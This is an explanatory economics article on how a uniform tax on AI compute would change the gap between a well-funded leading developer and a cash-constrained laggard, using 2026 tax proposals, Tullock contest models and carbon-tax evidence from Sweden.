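# How a uniform AI compute tax affects well-financed leaders and cash-constrained laggards

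## What is a uniform compute tax, and why would it matter who is short of cash?

A uniform compute tax charges every AI developer the same rate on computing power, whatever the developer's size, rank or finances. Computing power, or compute, means the chips and running time that developers use to train, study and serve AI models. People who favour such a tax mostly want to raise money or slow AI down, but it could also affect which developer ends up ahead. Some developers can raise almost any sum they can put to use, while others already spend all they have. The same rate may therefore cut one developer's purchases by more than another's, and so widen or narrow the gap between the developer with the most capable systems (the leader) and a developer behind it (a laggard). In some models of AI competition, a leader can be more careful when this gap is larger, so a tax that changes the gap might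 also unintentionally raise or lower safety.

### What developers do with compute

Training takes compute because a model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers over vast amounts of data. Developers also use compute for research, trying out new methods on smaller models, and most of those trials never reach a customer. Once a model is on sale, running it for users, which is called inference, takes compute every time. This demand is driving a very large building programme in the United States. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts this year's data-centre spending by the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest computing networks, at roughly $700 billion.

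Tax writers are drawn to compute partly because other things are hard to tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, which AI might displace. A tax on an input such as compute is due whether or not the buyer makes a profit. Compute is also countable. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation on a chip, and regulators already use it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, notes that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 executive order by President Biden both treated the quantity of compute as a rough sign of a model's capability and risk. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few countries, which makes it easier for those countries to control.

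### Where a government could charge the tax

A government could charge the tax when someone buys the chips, through a tariff or a sales tax on equipment. The owner would then pay once, and the amount wouldn't depend on how much the chips are used. The government could instead tax the electricity that data centres use. This tracks running time more closely, though a developer with efficient chips gets more computing from each taxed kilowatt-hour than a rival with old ones. Ramzanali's list also includes taxes on cloud computing and on the gross receipts of data centres.

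The most literal compute tax is a charge on computing operations, often called a FLOP tax. An article in the National Law Review describes it as a levy on the volume of compute a provider uses to train or run AI systems, and warns that providers might move the work to a country without one. None of Ramzanali's 34 entries is called a tax on computing operations.

A token tax applies further down the chain, to the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Representative Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, thinks tokens are practical to tax because sellers already count them to bill customers. *Position* also favors tokens. It acknowledges that FLOPs may be easier to audit, but argues that tokens are a steadier measure of the economic value that AI displaces, since the tax on a given output stays the same however much computing went into it.

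That is a drawback for the gap between developers. Training runs and failed experiments sell no tokens, so a token tax does not raise the price of the compute used to produce the next model. It can still reduce that compute indirectly, by taking money a developer would otherwise have spent on chips. A tax on chips, electricity or operations raises the price directly, and this case matters most here.

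Governments can set any of these taxes as a fixed sum per unit (a per-unit tax, such as one cent per kilowatt-hour) or as a percentage of the price (an ad valorem tax, such as an ordinary sales tax). In most versions, a data-centre operator or chip importer pays the tax to the government, and how much of it they pass on to the developer depends on the market between them.

### Raising money and slowing down

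Most American politicians who propose taxes on AI want revenue, usually for workers who lose their jobs. Others want less AI, or slower AI. The economist Simon Johnson, who is concerned about employment, has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a remark that the Cato Institute (2026) quotes with disapproval. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, look beyond employment and include "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI companies may shift onto everyone else. The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that tax policy should be used to make AI safer, since a great deal of money goes to capabilities and very little to safety (summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025).

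People who worry mainly about catastrophe tend to prefer limiting compute to pricing it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global "pause button" that would cut off access to compute for dangerous training runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does include a tax, but combines it with a hard cap on the compute a company may put into internal research and, as a backstop, a separate cap on single training runs. The tax applies below the first cap and is progressive, meaning the rate rises with use, so it would probably burden the largest developers more than a uniform tax would.

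The two aims conflict, because the more a tax reduces compute purchases, the less there is left to tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve. Opponents mostly object to slowing AI down. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues for retraining workers instead, and Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call, in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), that if you tax AI "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". These arguments concern the pace of a whole industry or country, not whether a tax would slow some developers more than others.

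### The proposals of 2026

No government appears to levy a uniform tax on developers' compute. The closest equivalent is a tax on data centres' electricity in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators of facilities of about one megawatt or more all pay the same rate, $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour they consume between 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2028, including electricity they generate themselves. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and returns any excess in proportion to what each operator paid.

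The Virginia tax is uniform, but it is not really a compute tax. It falls equally on a bank's servers and an AI developer's, and a developer that trains its models in Texas pays nothing. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which costs the state roughly three times the maximum the new tax can raise, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). Operators that qualify for the exemption probably still pay less for computing in Virginia than they would with neither measure.

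The closest match in Congress to a uniform compute tax is Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which would charge every data centre above one megawatt the same rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That is small compared with $700 billion of construction.

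Casar's bill, also from August, would tax output. Large AI companies would owe 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, and both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. Osmonbekov (2026) reports these figures in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* and says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of models.

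The proposal with the most political weight is Senator Ron Wyden's excise on the gross receipts of data centres. In a white paper, his staff describe a "low single-digit rate". A company that runs its own models in its own data centre has no receipts to tax, a problem that any compute tax would face. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore calculate a minimum taxable amount from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin, and tax that amount if it exceeded actual receipts. This would tax a developer's own training and research, which a charge on sales alone would miss.

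Wyden's plan is not uniform, though. The white paper exempts small local operators and gives all but the largest companies partial relief for equipment installed before 2024. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that the draft legislation that followed leaves the rate "to be determined" and sets a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers use. It also lists a 10 per cent excise on data-centre revenue from Senator Ruben Gallego, the highest rate among these proposals, and a bill from Senator Bernie Moreno that would tax away any state or local incentives. Wyden's text was still a discussion draft in late November 2026, but he is due to become chair of the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) treats some federal tax increase on data centres as a real possibility.

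### Two buyers and one price

A budget constraint is the limit that a buyer's money puts on what they can buy. A student with $60 a month for bus fares takes 30 rides at $2 each, and would take more if she had more money. If the fare rises to $3, she has to cut back to 20 rides, however much she likes the bus. Her neighbour also takes 30 rides a month, but his salary is high enough to cover the new fare for all of them. His response depends on what the rides are worth to him. He may change nothing, or he may start walking the short trips and cut down to 12 rides. You therefore can't tell from his finances alone whether he will cut back more than she does.

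A cash-constrained developer is in the student's position. It cannot raise more money on acceptable terms, so it would spend an extra dollar on compute. Size is a poor guide to whether a developer is constrained. A company with billions in the bank is constrained if investors have refused it another billion that it would have spent on chips. A small laboratory that has all the compute it can use is not constrained. Rank doesn't determine it either, since a leader can run short of cash and a laggard can have a rich parent company.

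If the laggard is the one short of cash, many people will first think that a uniform tax widens the gap, because the rich leader can pay the higher price and carry on while the laggard has to give something up. It is at least as natural to think that the tax falls hardest on whoever buys most, and politicians have said so. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose plan for an energy tax Jacobs describes in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, wrote that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Wyden's staff expect their tax to fall mainly on the companies "most able to pay". On this view, the tax hurts the leader more and the gap narrows.

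An invented numerical example illustrates both points. Compute costs 1 per unit. The leader has ample funds and buys 16 units, stopping there only because a seventeenth would not be worth its price. The laggard spends its entire budget of 4 on 4 units and would buy more if it could. A simple measure of the leader's margin is the compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the laggard's, which here is 4.

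Now the government puts a 25 per cent tax on compute, and sellers pass all of it on, so both developers face a price of 1.25. The rate is chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and is well above the 10 per cent that Gallego proposes for data-centre revenue. Because both developers start from a price of 1, a tax of 25 per cent is the same as a tax of 0.25 per unit.

If neither developer changed its purchases, the leader would owe 4 in tax and the laggard 1. The leader's tax bill would equal the laggard's entire budget, which is Warren's point. But the laggard would need 5 to keep its 4 units, and it has only 4. The leader would need 20 to keep its 16 units and can find the money, but it would spend that much only if the last few units were worth the new price.

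## Could the same tax leave the leader's margin unchanged?

A uniform tax could leave the leader's margin unchanged. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of fixed value, and each one's chance of winning depends only on how its compute compares with its rival's. The tax then cuts both developers' purchases by the same percentage, so the ratio of their compute stays the same, even though one is short of cash and the other isn't. Real developers will not fit these conditions exactly, so the result is useful mainly as a benchmark for identifying what has to be different before the tax can favour either side.

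### What the last unit is worth

Whether the leader in the example keeps buying 16 units depends on what the last few are worth to it. To work that out, we need a contest model, in which developers spend to win a prize and each one's chance depends on its effort relative to the others'. The best-known is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which a player who puts in x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). As in a raffle, someone with 16 of the 20 tickets has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and each extra ticket helps a little less than the one before.

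Suppose winning is worth 100 to either developer. The prize could be the profits from having the best AI systems, or a market worth 100 that the developers divide in proportion to their compute. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) first uses the formula for a divided market. The arithmetic is the same in both cases for a developer that cares only about expected profit.

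The laggard has 4 units. The leader chooses the number of units, x, that makes its expected winnings minus its costs as large as possible:

100 × x/(x + 4) − x

It should keep buying until one more unit adds only 1, the price of a unit, to its expected winnings. That happens when 100 × 4/(x + 4)² = 1, which gives

x = √(100 × 4) − 4 = 20 − 4 = 16.

This explains the leader's 16 units. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and an expected profit of 80 − 16 = 64.

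In this example, the laggard is behind only because it is short of cash. It has 4 units against the leader's 16, so one more unit would add about 100 × 16/20² = 4 to its expected winnings and cost only 1. If it had the money, it would answer the leader's 16 units by buying 24. The leader would then respond, and the two would settle at 25 units each.

### Counting in money

The tax raises the price from 1 to 1.25. The simplest way to find its effect is to stop counting units of compute and count money. Write X and Y for what the leader and the laggard spend on compute, tax included, and p for the price. They get X/p and Y/p units, so the leader's chance of winning is

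(X/p) / (X/p + Y/p) = X/(X + Y).

The price of compute cancels out of the leader's expected profit, which is 100 × X/(X + Y) − X when the leader spends X and the laggard spends Y. The laggard still cannot spend more than 4. Since the tax changes neither the profit formula nor the laggard's spending limit, the leader still spends 16 and the laggard still spends 4.

Their money buys less, though. The leader gets 16/1.25 = 12.8 units and the laggard gets 4/1.25 = 3.2, so the absolute gap falls from 12 units to 9.6. The leader pays 3.2 in tax and the laggard pays 0.8. Senator Warren is right that the bigger buyer pays more, but each pays in proportion to its compute, so the ratio is still 4 and the leader's chance of winning is still 80 per cent.

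The rich leader cuts back by the same proportion as the poor laggard, and taxing them one at a time helps explain why. If only the laggard paid the tax, it would drop to 3.2 units and the leader would buy 14.7, for a ratio of about 4.6. People who expect the tax to hurt the laggard have this effect in mind. If only the leader paid, it would drop to 13.9 units against the laggard's 4, for a ratio of about 3.5. When both pay, the two effects cancel exactly and the ratio is the same as without the tax. The leader cuts back partly because compute costs more and partly because its last few units improve its chances less against a weaker rival.

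The developers' expected profits don't change either. The leader still expects 64 and the laggard 20 − 4 = 16, while the government collects 4. The sellers' receipts, net of tax, fall from 20 to 16, but if their costs fall by the same amount, they lose nothing. The tax replaces chip spending that the developers were using to cancel out each other's efforts. *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) works out when a tax on firms competing for a prize raises revenue without reducing their profits.

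### It does not matter who is short of cash

The cancellation does not depend on which developer is constrained. If both are, each spends its whole budget before and after the tax, so their compute ratio always equals their budget ratio.

If neither is short of cash, something else must explain why one is behind. Suppose the laggard has plenty of money but winning is worth only 25 to it, perhaps because it has fewer customers. Its best choice against the leader's 16 units is √(25 × 16) − 16 = 4 units, and the leader's best choice against 4 is still 16. These are the same purchases as in the original example, and the tax again reduces them to 12.8 and 3.2. The laggard's lack of cash in the original example explains why the ratio is 4, but does not affect how the ratio responds to the tax. Similarly, Dickson and colleagues find that for identical contestants without budget limits, effort falls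 in inverse proportion to its unit cost, while total spending as a share of the prize does not depend on the unit cost.

The same result holds if the budget limit is softer, so that a laggard might be able to borrow more, but at interest rates that rise with the amount. Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, point out that when contestants must borrow, the contest can cost them more than they spend on it. But the extra cost of borrowing depends on how much money the laggard borrows, not on how many chips the money buys, so the price still cancels out.

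This result doesn't depend on the exact raffle formula. More general Tullock contests raise each side's effort to some power before comparing them, so a given advantage in compute can count for more or less. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) notes that the chances in all these contests stay the same if both sides' resources are multiplied by the same number. A uniform tax does this, since it multiplies what each budget buys by 1/1.25. The general version may also suit AI better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites experiments on neural networks to support its assumption that a system's performance grows as a power of the compute behind it. It also assumes that a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Together, these assumptions make a Tullock contest.

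The result holds even if the developer with the most compute wins outright, a contest economists call an all-pay auction because the losers don't get their money back. When everyone pays the same price for compute, whoever spends the most has the most compute, whatever that price is. A leader with ample funds can therefore guarantee a win over a laggard with a budget of 4 by spending slightly more than 4, regardless of the tax.

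### Caps and taxes

Economists have argued about a similar question in lobbying, namely what happens if the government limits how much each contestant can spend. Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a strict limit can increase their total spending. In their model, two lobbyists compete in an all-pay auction for a prize that one values more than the other.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 25 to the weaker. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, since the other could bid slightly more, so both choose their bids at random from a range. According to Che and Gale's formulas, the stronger one wins 87.5 per cent of the time and the two together spend about 15.6 on average. If nobody may spend more than 10, the stronger lobbyist can no longer deter the weaker one by threatening to outbid it. Both spend 10, total spending rises to 20, and each wins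 half the time. With these values, any cap between about 7.8 and 12.5 raises the total.

A compute tax doesn't work like this, though if it did, it could close the leader's margin and increase spending on the race. Kaplan and Wettstein explain the reason in a 2006 comment, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, where they observe that many caps only make it more expensive to spend beyond a certain point. American baseball teams that go over their salary cap, for example, pay a luxury tax in proportion to the excess. Kaplan and Wettstein find that when both contestants have the same costs, this kind of cap lowers their bids but doesn't change their average spending or their chances of winning. With prizes of 100 and 25, the contestants still spend 12.5 and about 3.1 on average, and the stronger one still wins 87.5 per cent of the time.

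A compute tax is like the luxury tax. The leader can still buy any amount of compute by paying the tax, so it can outspend the laggard whenever it wants to. A hard limit on a company's compute use is much closer to Che and Gale's cap and would constrain the leader first.

Che and Gale (2006), in a reply with the same title, accept the point and explain it by having each lobbyist choose how much cost to bear instead of how much to bid. This is the same step as counting compute in money. They extend the result to lobbyists who find it unequally costly to raise money, for whom a fine still changes nothing. They find an exception for penalties that add the same burden to a given bid whoever makes it, such as a risk of prison. Such a penalty takes away more of the stronger lobbyist's advantage and makes the contest closer.

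### Has anyone solved this exact case?

No published model seems to combine a common tax on compute, a leader with ample funds and a laggard at its budget limit. The neutrality result for that combination comes instead from a short derivation using the standard formula.

The closest work on contests covers either cash constraints or the tax, but not both. *Asymmetric contests with liquidity constraints* models two unequal bidders who may run short of cash, and finds that giving more wealth to a constrained weaker bidder always makes the contest more balanced. The same is true in the running example. If the laggard's budget rose from 4 to 9, the leader would buy 21 units and the ratio would fall from 4 to about 2.3. But the paper's results concern the bidders' wealth, not the price of effort. Grossmann's *Endogenous Liquidity Constraints in a Dynamic Contest* studies two contests in a row,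 where losing the first can leave a contestant short of cash for the second. Glazer and Konrad study the tax, but they ask whether it costs the firms anything.

Of the models of AI development, Jensen and colleagues' comes closest to addressing this question. Developers buy compute at a common price and compete for a prize, and the researchers study how changing the price affects safety. However, their main result for a single price assumes identical developers, whose compute ratio is 1 at any price, and no developer has a budget limit. They could not find a general formula, so they solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameters.

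More recent models leave out the purchase of compute, so they don't show what a tax on it would do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and it decides only what share to devote to making its models more capable. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms whose technology advances at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop.

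### A general rule

You don't need a full contest model to work out which way the ratio moves. It is enough to know each developer's price elasticity, the percentage fall in the compute it buys when the price rises by one per cent, after rivals have also adjusted. If the leader buys 0.4 per cent less and the laggard 1 per cent less, the ratio rises by about 0.6 per cent. In general, for each one per cent rise in price:

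percentage change in the compute ratio = laggard's elasticity − leader's elasticity

A laggard with a fixed budget for compute has an elasticity of 1, because the amount it buys equals its budget divided by the price. The tax therefore raises the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's if the leader's elasticity is below 1, and lowers it if the leader's elasticity is above 1. In the Tullock contest the leader's elasticity is also 1, so the tax leaves the ratio unchanged.

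Small changes compound over a 25 per cent price rise, so the new ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's is 4 × 1.25^(1 − e), where e is the leader's elasticity. In every row, the laggard has 4 units before the tax and 3.2 after it.

| Leader's elasticity | Leader's compute | Leader's spending, with tax | Compute ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
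| 0 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 4.47 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The spending column gives a simpler test. Because the laggard always spends 4, the ratio is the leader's spending divided by 4. It therefore widens if the leader's total bill for compute goes up after the tax and narrows if the bill goes down. An outsider could check this from the leader's accounts without knowing the elasticities, provided that nothing else had changed in the meantime.

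The ratio and the absolute gap can move in opposite directions. If the leader's elasticity is 0.5, the leader goes from 4 times the laggard's compute to almost 4.5 times, while the gap shrinks from 12 units to 11. The ratio rises and the gap shrinks whenever the leader's elasticity is between about 0.23 and 1. Someone who cares about the number of extra chips could therefore say the tax reduced the leader's margin, while someone who looks at the ratio would say it grew.

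It also matters that the elasticity is measured after rivals have adjusted. In the running example, if the laggard stayed at 4 units, the leader's elasticity would be only about 0.63 at first. The rest of the leader's response comes from the laggard cutting back. An economist who measured how one developer responds to prices while its rivals did not adjust would get 0.63 and wrongly conclude that the tax widens the ratio.

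### What breaks the result

The ratio stays fixed only if several conditions hold at once. If one fails, the two elasticities will usually differ, and the ratio will then move in the direction given by the rule.

- Both developers face the same percentage rise in price. An ad valorem tax achieves this if sellers pass it on equally to both. A per-unit tax doesn't if one developer gets its compute more cheaply. With neither side constrained and equal prizes, *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) shows that the effort ratio is the inverse of the ratio of unit costs. So a leader that pays 1 per unit against a laggard's 2 has twice the compute. A tax of 25 per cent leaves this alone, but a tax of 0.25 per unit makes the prices 1.25 and 2.25 and cuts the ratio to 1.8. It works like the prison risk in Che and Gale's reply.

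- The prize is worth the same after the tax. Serving customers takes compute too, so a tax could make winning less profitable, and the leader would then have less reason to spend.

- Only relative compute matters. If a useful training run needed at least 3.5 units, the laggard's 3.2 would put it out of the race. If the chance of winning depended on the absolute gap, the price would not cancel, because the same difference in spending would buy a smaller difference in compute. Nor would it cancel if part of a developer's strength came from something the tax doesn't touch, such as better algorithms.

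- The laggard's limit is a fixed sum of money. A laggard that can get only 4 units because chips are scarce, and has cash to spare, will pay the tax and keep all 4. The leader will cut back to 13.9 and the ratio will fall to about 3.5. If the tax frightens the laggard's investors into giving it less, the ratio will rise instead.

- The leader is free to adjust. If it has already signed contracts for its compute, it may have to keep buying and pay the tax on top.

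## When does the tax widen the leader's margin?

In the benchmark contest, the tax cuts each developer's compute by 20 per cent, so anything that shelters the leader's purchases or adds to the laggard's losses can widen the compute ratio. Contracts, chips bought before the tax, promises to customers, a minimum useful scale and the way lenders treat a borrower with less money can all do this. The sizes given for these effects are calculated from the running example, not measured from real developers. There is some evidence from real firms on how a shortage of cash changes the response to a tax, but it comes from carbon pricing.

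### A leader that keeps buying the same amount

Suppose the leader will pay whatever it costs for a cluster (a large group of chips that work together as one machine) of 16 units, perhaps because it has planned a building and a training run around that size. Its elasticity is then 0, and the ratio rises from 4 to 5.

Keeping to the plan costs the leader very little. With 16 units against the laggard's 3.2, the leader has an 83 per cent chance of winning and an expected profit of 63.3, compared with 64 if it cut back to its best choice of 12.8 units. The laggard loses much more, since its expected profit falls from 16 to 12.7 if the leader keeps to the plan instead of cutting back. So the leader wouldn't need a strong reason to keep its cluster at the planned size.

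A contract can have the same effect on a leader that cares only about profit. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the compute. If the government taxes use, each unit the leader runs adds only the 0.25 tax to its costs. The last unit is worth about 0.87 to the leader, so it will run all 16 units.

The leader's commitment has to cover more than 12.8 units to make a difference, because the leader would buy that many anyway. A contract for 14 units gives a ratio of about 4.4. When the contract ends, the leader cuts its purchases to 12.8 units and the ratio goes back to 4. If the laggard has signed contracts too, its budget won't cover the tax on them, so it would have to renegotiate, default or find a seller willing to absorb the tax.

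### Chips bought before the tax

A tariff or sales tax on chips doesn't apply to chips a developer already owns. Suppose that 10 of the leader's 16 units and 1 of the laggard's 4 are already running when the tax starts. The leader had planned to spend 6 on the rest, and the laggard 3. If they still spend those sums, the leader gets 4.8 new units, for a total of 14.8, and the laggard gets 2.4, for a total of 3.4. The ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's rises from 4 to 4.35.

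The ratio rises here because the leader owns a larger share of its compute than the laggard does (63 per cent against 25 per cent). If each owned half of the compute it planned to use and again spent the same money on the rest, the ratio would stay at 4.

This effect is less robust than the first because it depends on the leader still spending the 6 it had planned. A profit-maximising leader would spend less. It buys another chip only if that chip is worth 1.25, and owning ten already doesn't lower that price. Against a laggard with 3.4 units, the leader's best total is about 13.1, so it buys only 3.1 new units and the ratio falls to about 3.9. The ratio falls because the laggard's old unit shelters it from part of the tax, while the leader cuts back almost as far as it would have with no old chips. For the ratio to widen, the leader must still spend more than 4.5. That could happen if its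 board sets a yearly chip budget and sticks to it, or if it has signed a contract.

Old chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones, and their replacements are taxable. A tax on electricity or on computing operations wouldn't have this effect, since it would apply to old chips too.

### Compute promised to customers

A developer that loses compute can often cut research more easily than service to customers, at least for a while, because nobody outside the company has a contract for the research. Suppose the leader has promised customers 4 of its 16 units and the laggard has promised 2 of its 4. That leaves 12 and 2 units for research, a ratio of 6. The tax then cuts each developer's compute by 20%, to 12.8 and 3.2 units. If both keep their promises, they have 8.8 and 1.2 units left for research, and the ratio rises to 7.33.

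The ratio of total compute is still 4, so an outsider counting chips would see no change. The damage would show up later, in the next generation of models. The research ratio rises because the laggard has promised half of its compute and the leader only a quarter. If both had promised the same share, the research ratio wouldn't change, and if the leader had promised the larger share, it would fall.

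Unlike the effect of old chips, this effect remains if the leader recalculates its best choice. If only research compute counts towards winning the prize, the leader's best response to the laggard's 1.2 units is about 8.6 units of research, a ratio of about 7.2.

The effect depends largely on whether the developers can raise their prices. If both can pass on to customers the whole tax on the compute they sell, each keeps its original research budget, 12 for the leader and 2 for the laggard. After the tax, these budgets buy 9.6 and 1.6 units of compute, so the ratio stays at 6. If both can pass on only half, the ratio rises to about 6.6. The laggard fares worst if only the leader can raise its prices, perhaps because the leader's models are better and its customers have no alternative. The leader then has 9.6 units for research and the laggard has 1.2, a ratio of 8.

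### A minimum useful scale

If a competitive training run needs at least 3.5 units, the tax leaves the laggard unable to afford one. The tax rate matters more here than elsewhere, because the laggard is not shut out until it can afford less than 3.5 units. In the example, that happens at a tax of about 14 per cent. At 10 per cent, the laggard could still afford about 3.6 units.

A laggard that can't afford the minimum might save until it can. If its budget of 4 arrives evenly over a year, saving for 3.5 units takes ten and a half months at the old price and about thirteen months at the new one. That wait may be tolerable, or the minimum may have risen by then.

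The laggard might also leave the frontier and sell products built on other companies' models. The leader's margin over it would then be as wide as possible, though whether a race with fewer developers is safer is a separate question. If the leader has no other rivals to outspend, it would buy much less compute than before.

The laggard's other option is to sell itself to a richer company. It might accept an offer that it would have refused when it could compete alone. If the new parent will fund every purchase that is worth its price, the laggard is no longer cash-constrained. Each developer would then buy 20 units at the taxed price, and the ratio would fall from 4:1 to 1:1. So a minimum scale can produce either the largest widening in the example or the largest narrowing, depending on whether a richer company buys the laggard.

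### When lenders look at the borrower's own money

So far the laggard has had a fixed budget of 4. Suppose instead that it has 1 of its own money and that investors will lend it 3 for every 1 it puts in. If the tax on the compute that serves its customers reduces its profits by 0.1, its own funds fall to 0.9 and investors lend 2.7. The 0.1 loss therefore cuts its budget by 0.4, to 3.6, which buys 2.88 units. The leader adjusts to about 12.3 units, and the ratio of its compute to the laggard's rises to 4.27.

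Lenders have a reason to behave like this. Heider and Inderst (2022), in *A Corporate Finance Perspective on Environmental Policy*, build on a standard model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole, in which lenders can't see whether a manager is doing the job properly. They therefore insist that the manager keep enough of the proceeds to have something to lose. This limits what the firm can promise to repay, and so how much it can borrow. When the limit binds, the number of units the firm can buy is

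I = A / (1 + b/q − P + z)

Here A is the firm's own money, P is the price at which it sells its output, and b/q is the part of that price that has to stay with the manager. A unit costs 1 before the tax, and the tax adds z, which includes any spending to reduce the taxed pollution.

The formula treats the laggard's own cash as a down payment on compute. Suppose a unit costs 1 before the tax and lenders can count on getting back 0.75 of that, which is P − b/q. The laggard must put in the other 0.25, so its cash of 1 buys 4 units. The tax raises the cost of a unit to 1.25, but the unit earns no more than before, so lenders still advance only 0.75. The down payment doubles to 0.5, and the laggard can buy only 2 units. In the running example, a leader facing this laggard buys about 10.6 units, so the ratio of its compute to the laggard's rises to 5.3.

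That is more than the leader's fixed cluster produced, and the laggard's own money hasn't changed. The result assumes that the laggard can't raise its prices. If customers paid the whole 0.25, lenders would advance 1 per unit and the laggard could buy 4 units again. The result also applies better to borrowing than to selling shares, because an investor who buys shares in a lab is betting on a small chance of a very large return and may care little about this year's tax.

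### How high should a tax be when firms have to borrow?

Economists usually advise setting a tax on a harmful activity equal to the harm it does to others, a rule that goes back to Arthur Pigou. Hoffmann, Inderst and Moslener (2013), in *Taxing Externalities under Financing Constraints*, show why the best rate is lower when firms have to borrow. In their model, firms start with no money, and lenders again cannot see the manager's effort. The more a firm owes, the less its manager gains from success and the less effort the manager makes.

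Under the functions in the paper's numerical example, a project that pays 10 if it succeeds has about an 89 per cent chance of success if the firm borrows 1, and about a 72 per cent chance if it borrows 2. Doubling the debt therefore raises the value lost to poor effort about sixfold, from about 0.06 to about 0.38.

A pollution tax makes firms borrow more, either to pay it or to install cleaner equipment, and the extra borrowing reduces their effort. If the tax rate equals the harm from pollution, this lost effort means that the last bit of pollution avoided costs society more than it is worth. A second reason to set the rate below the harm is that, even if the government returns the revenue in equal shares, firms that find pollution expensive to avoid pay in more than they get back. These firms already borrow the most, so the transfer hurts them more than it helps the others.

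This suggests that the compute ratio doesn't capture all of a cash-constrained AI developer's losses. A laggard that borrowed to pay the tax could keep all its chips but use them less well.

Heider and Inderst reach the same conclusion as Hoffmann and colleagues when a whole industry is short of money, because the tax then shrinks an industry that may already be too small. They reach the opposite conclusion when only some firms are short of money and these include the cleaner ones. Richer, dirtier firms then set the price of the product. A higher tax raises that price by more than it raises the cleaner firms' costs, so lenders will advance the cleaner firms more. If the manager's share is 0.5 and the cleaner firms gain 0.1 per unit, the amount they can buy rises from 2 to 2.5 times their own money. A cash-constrained laggard might benefit similarly if it earned more from each unit of compute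 than the rivals who set the price of AI services. But a company that is behind seems at least as likely to need more compute than those rivals for the same sales, and then higher prices won't cover its tax.

Döttling and Rola-Janicka's *Too levered for Pigou* models firms that have old debts to renew when the tax arrives. Some must sell equipment at a loss, which is again a reason to set the tax below the harm from pollution. But pollution may also damage the assets that firms borrow against, as when a warmer climate makes buildings less valuable. In that case, a tax that reduces pollution makes it easier to borrow, and the best tax may exceed the harm.

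A tax on new chips could do something similar by raising the value of used ones, but it wouldn't help the laggard much. With one old unit as collateral, the laggard could borrow at most an extra 0.25, compared with the 3 it had planned to spend.

All three papers examine which tax is best for society. None models a leader and a laggard competing for a prize, so the compute ratios here come from applying their reasoning and are not the papers' own results.

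### Evidence from Sweden and California

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991. *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2023) followed about 4,000 Swedish manufacturers from 1990 to 2015, which together produced 85 to 90 per cent of the sector's carbon dioxide. Firms faced different rates, so the study could separate the tax's effect from other events. In 1991 and 1992, for example, the government capped the tax as a percentage of a firm's sales. A firm above the cap could owe a great deal and still pay nothing for its next tonne, so it had little reason to cut emissions. The study compared each firm's emissions per unit of sales with the cost of its next unit of emissions over the previous three years.

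They estimate an elasticity of about 2 overall. For firms that are larger, older or pay higher dividends than others in their industry, and so probably have easier access to money, the estimates run from 2.1 to 2.9. For smaller, younger or lower-dividend firms, they run from 0.5 to 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap appears only in industries where cutting emissions is expensive. During the banking crisis of 2008 and 2009, the elasticity fell to around 1 for the better-financed firms and around zero for the others.

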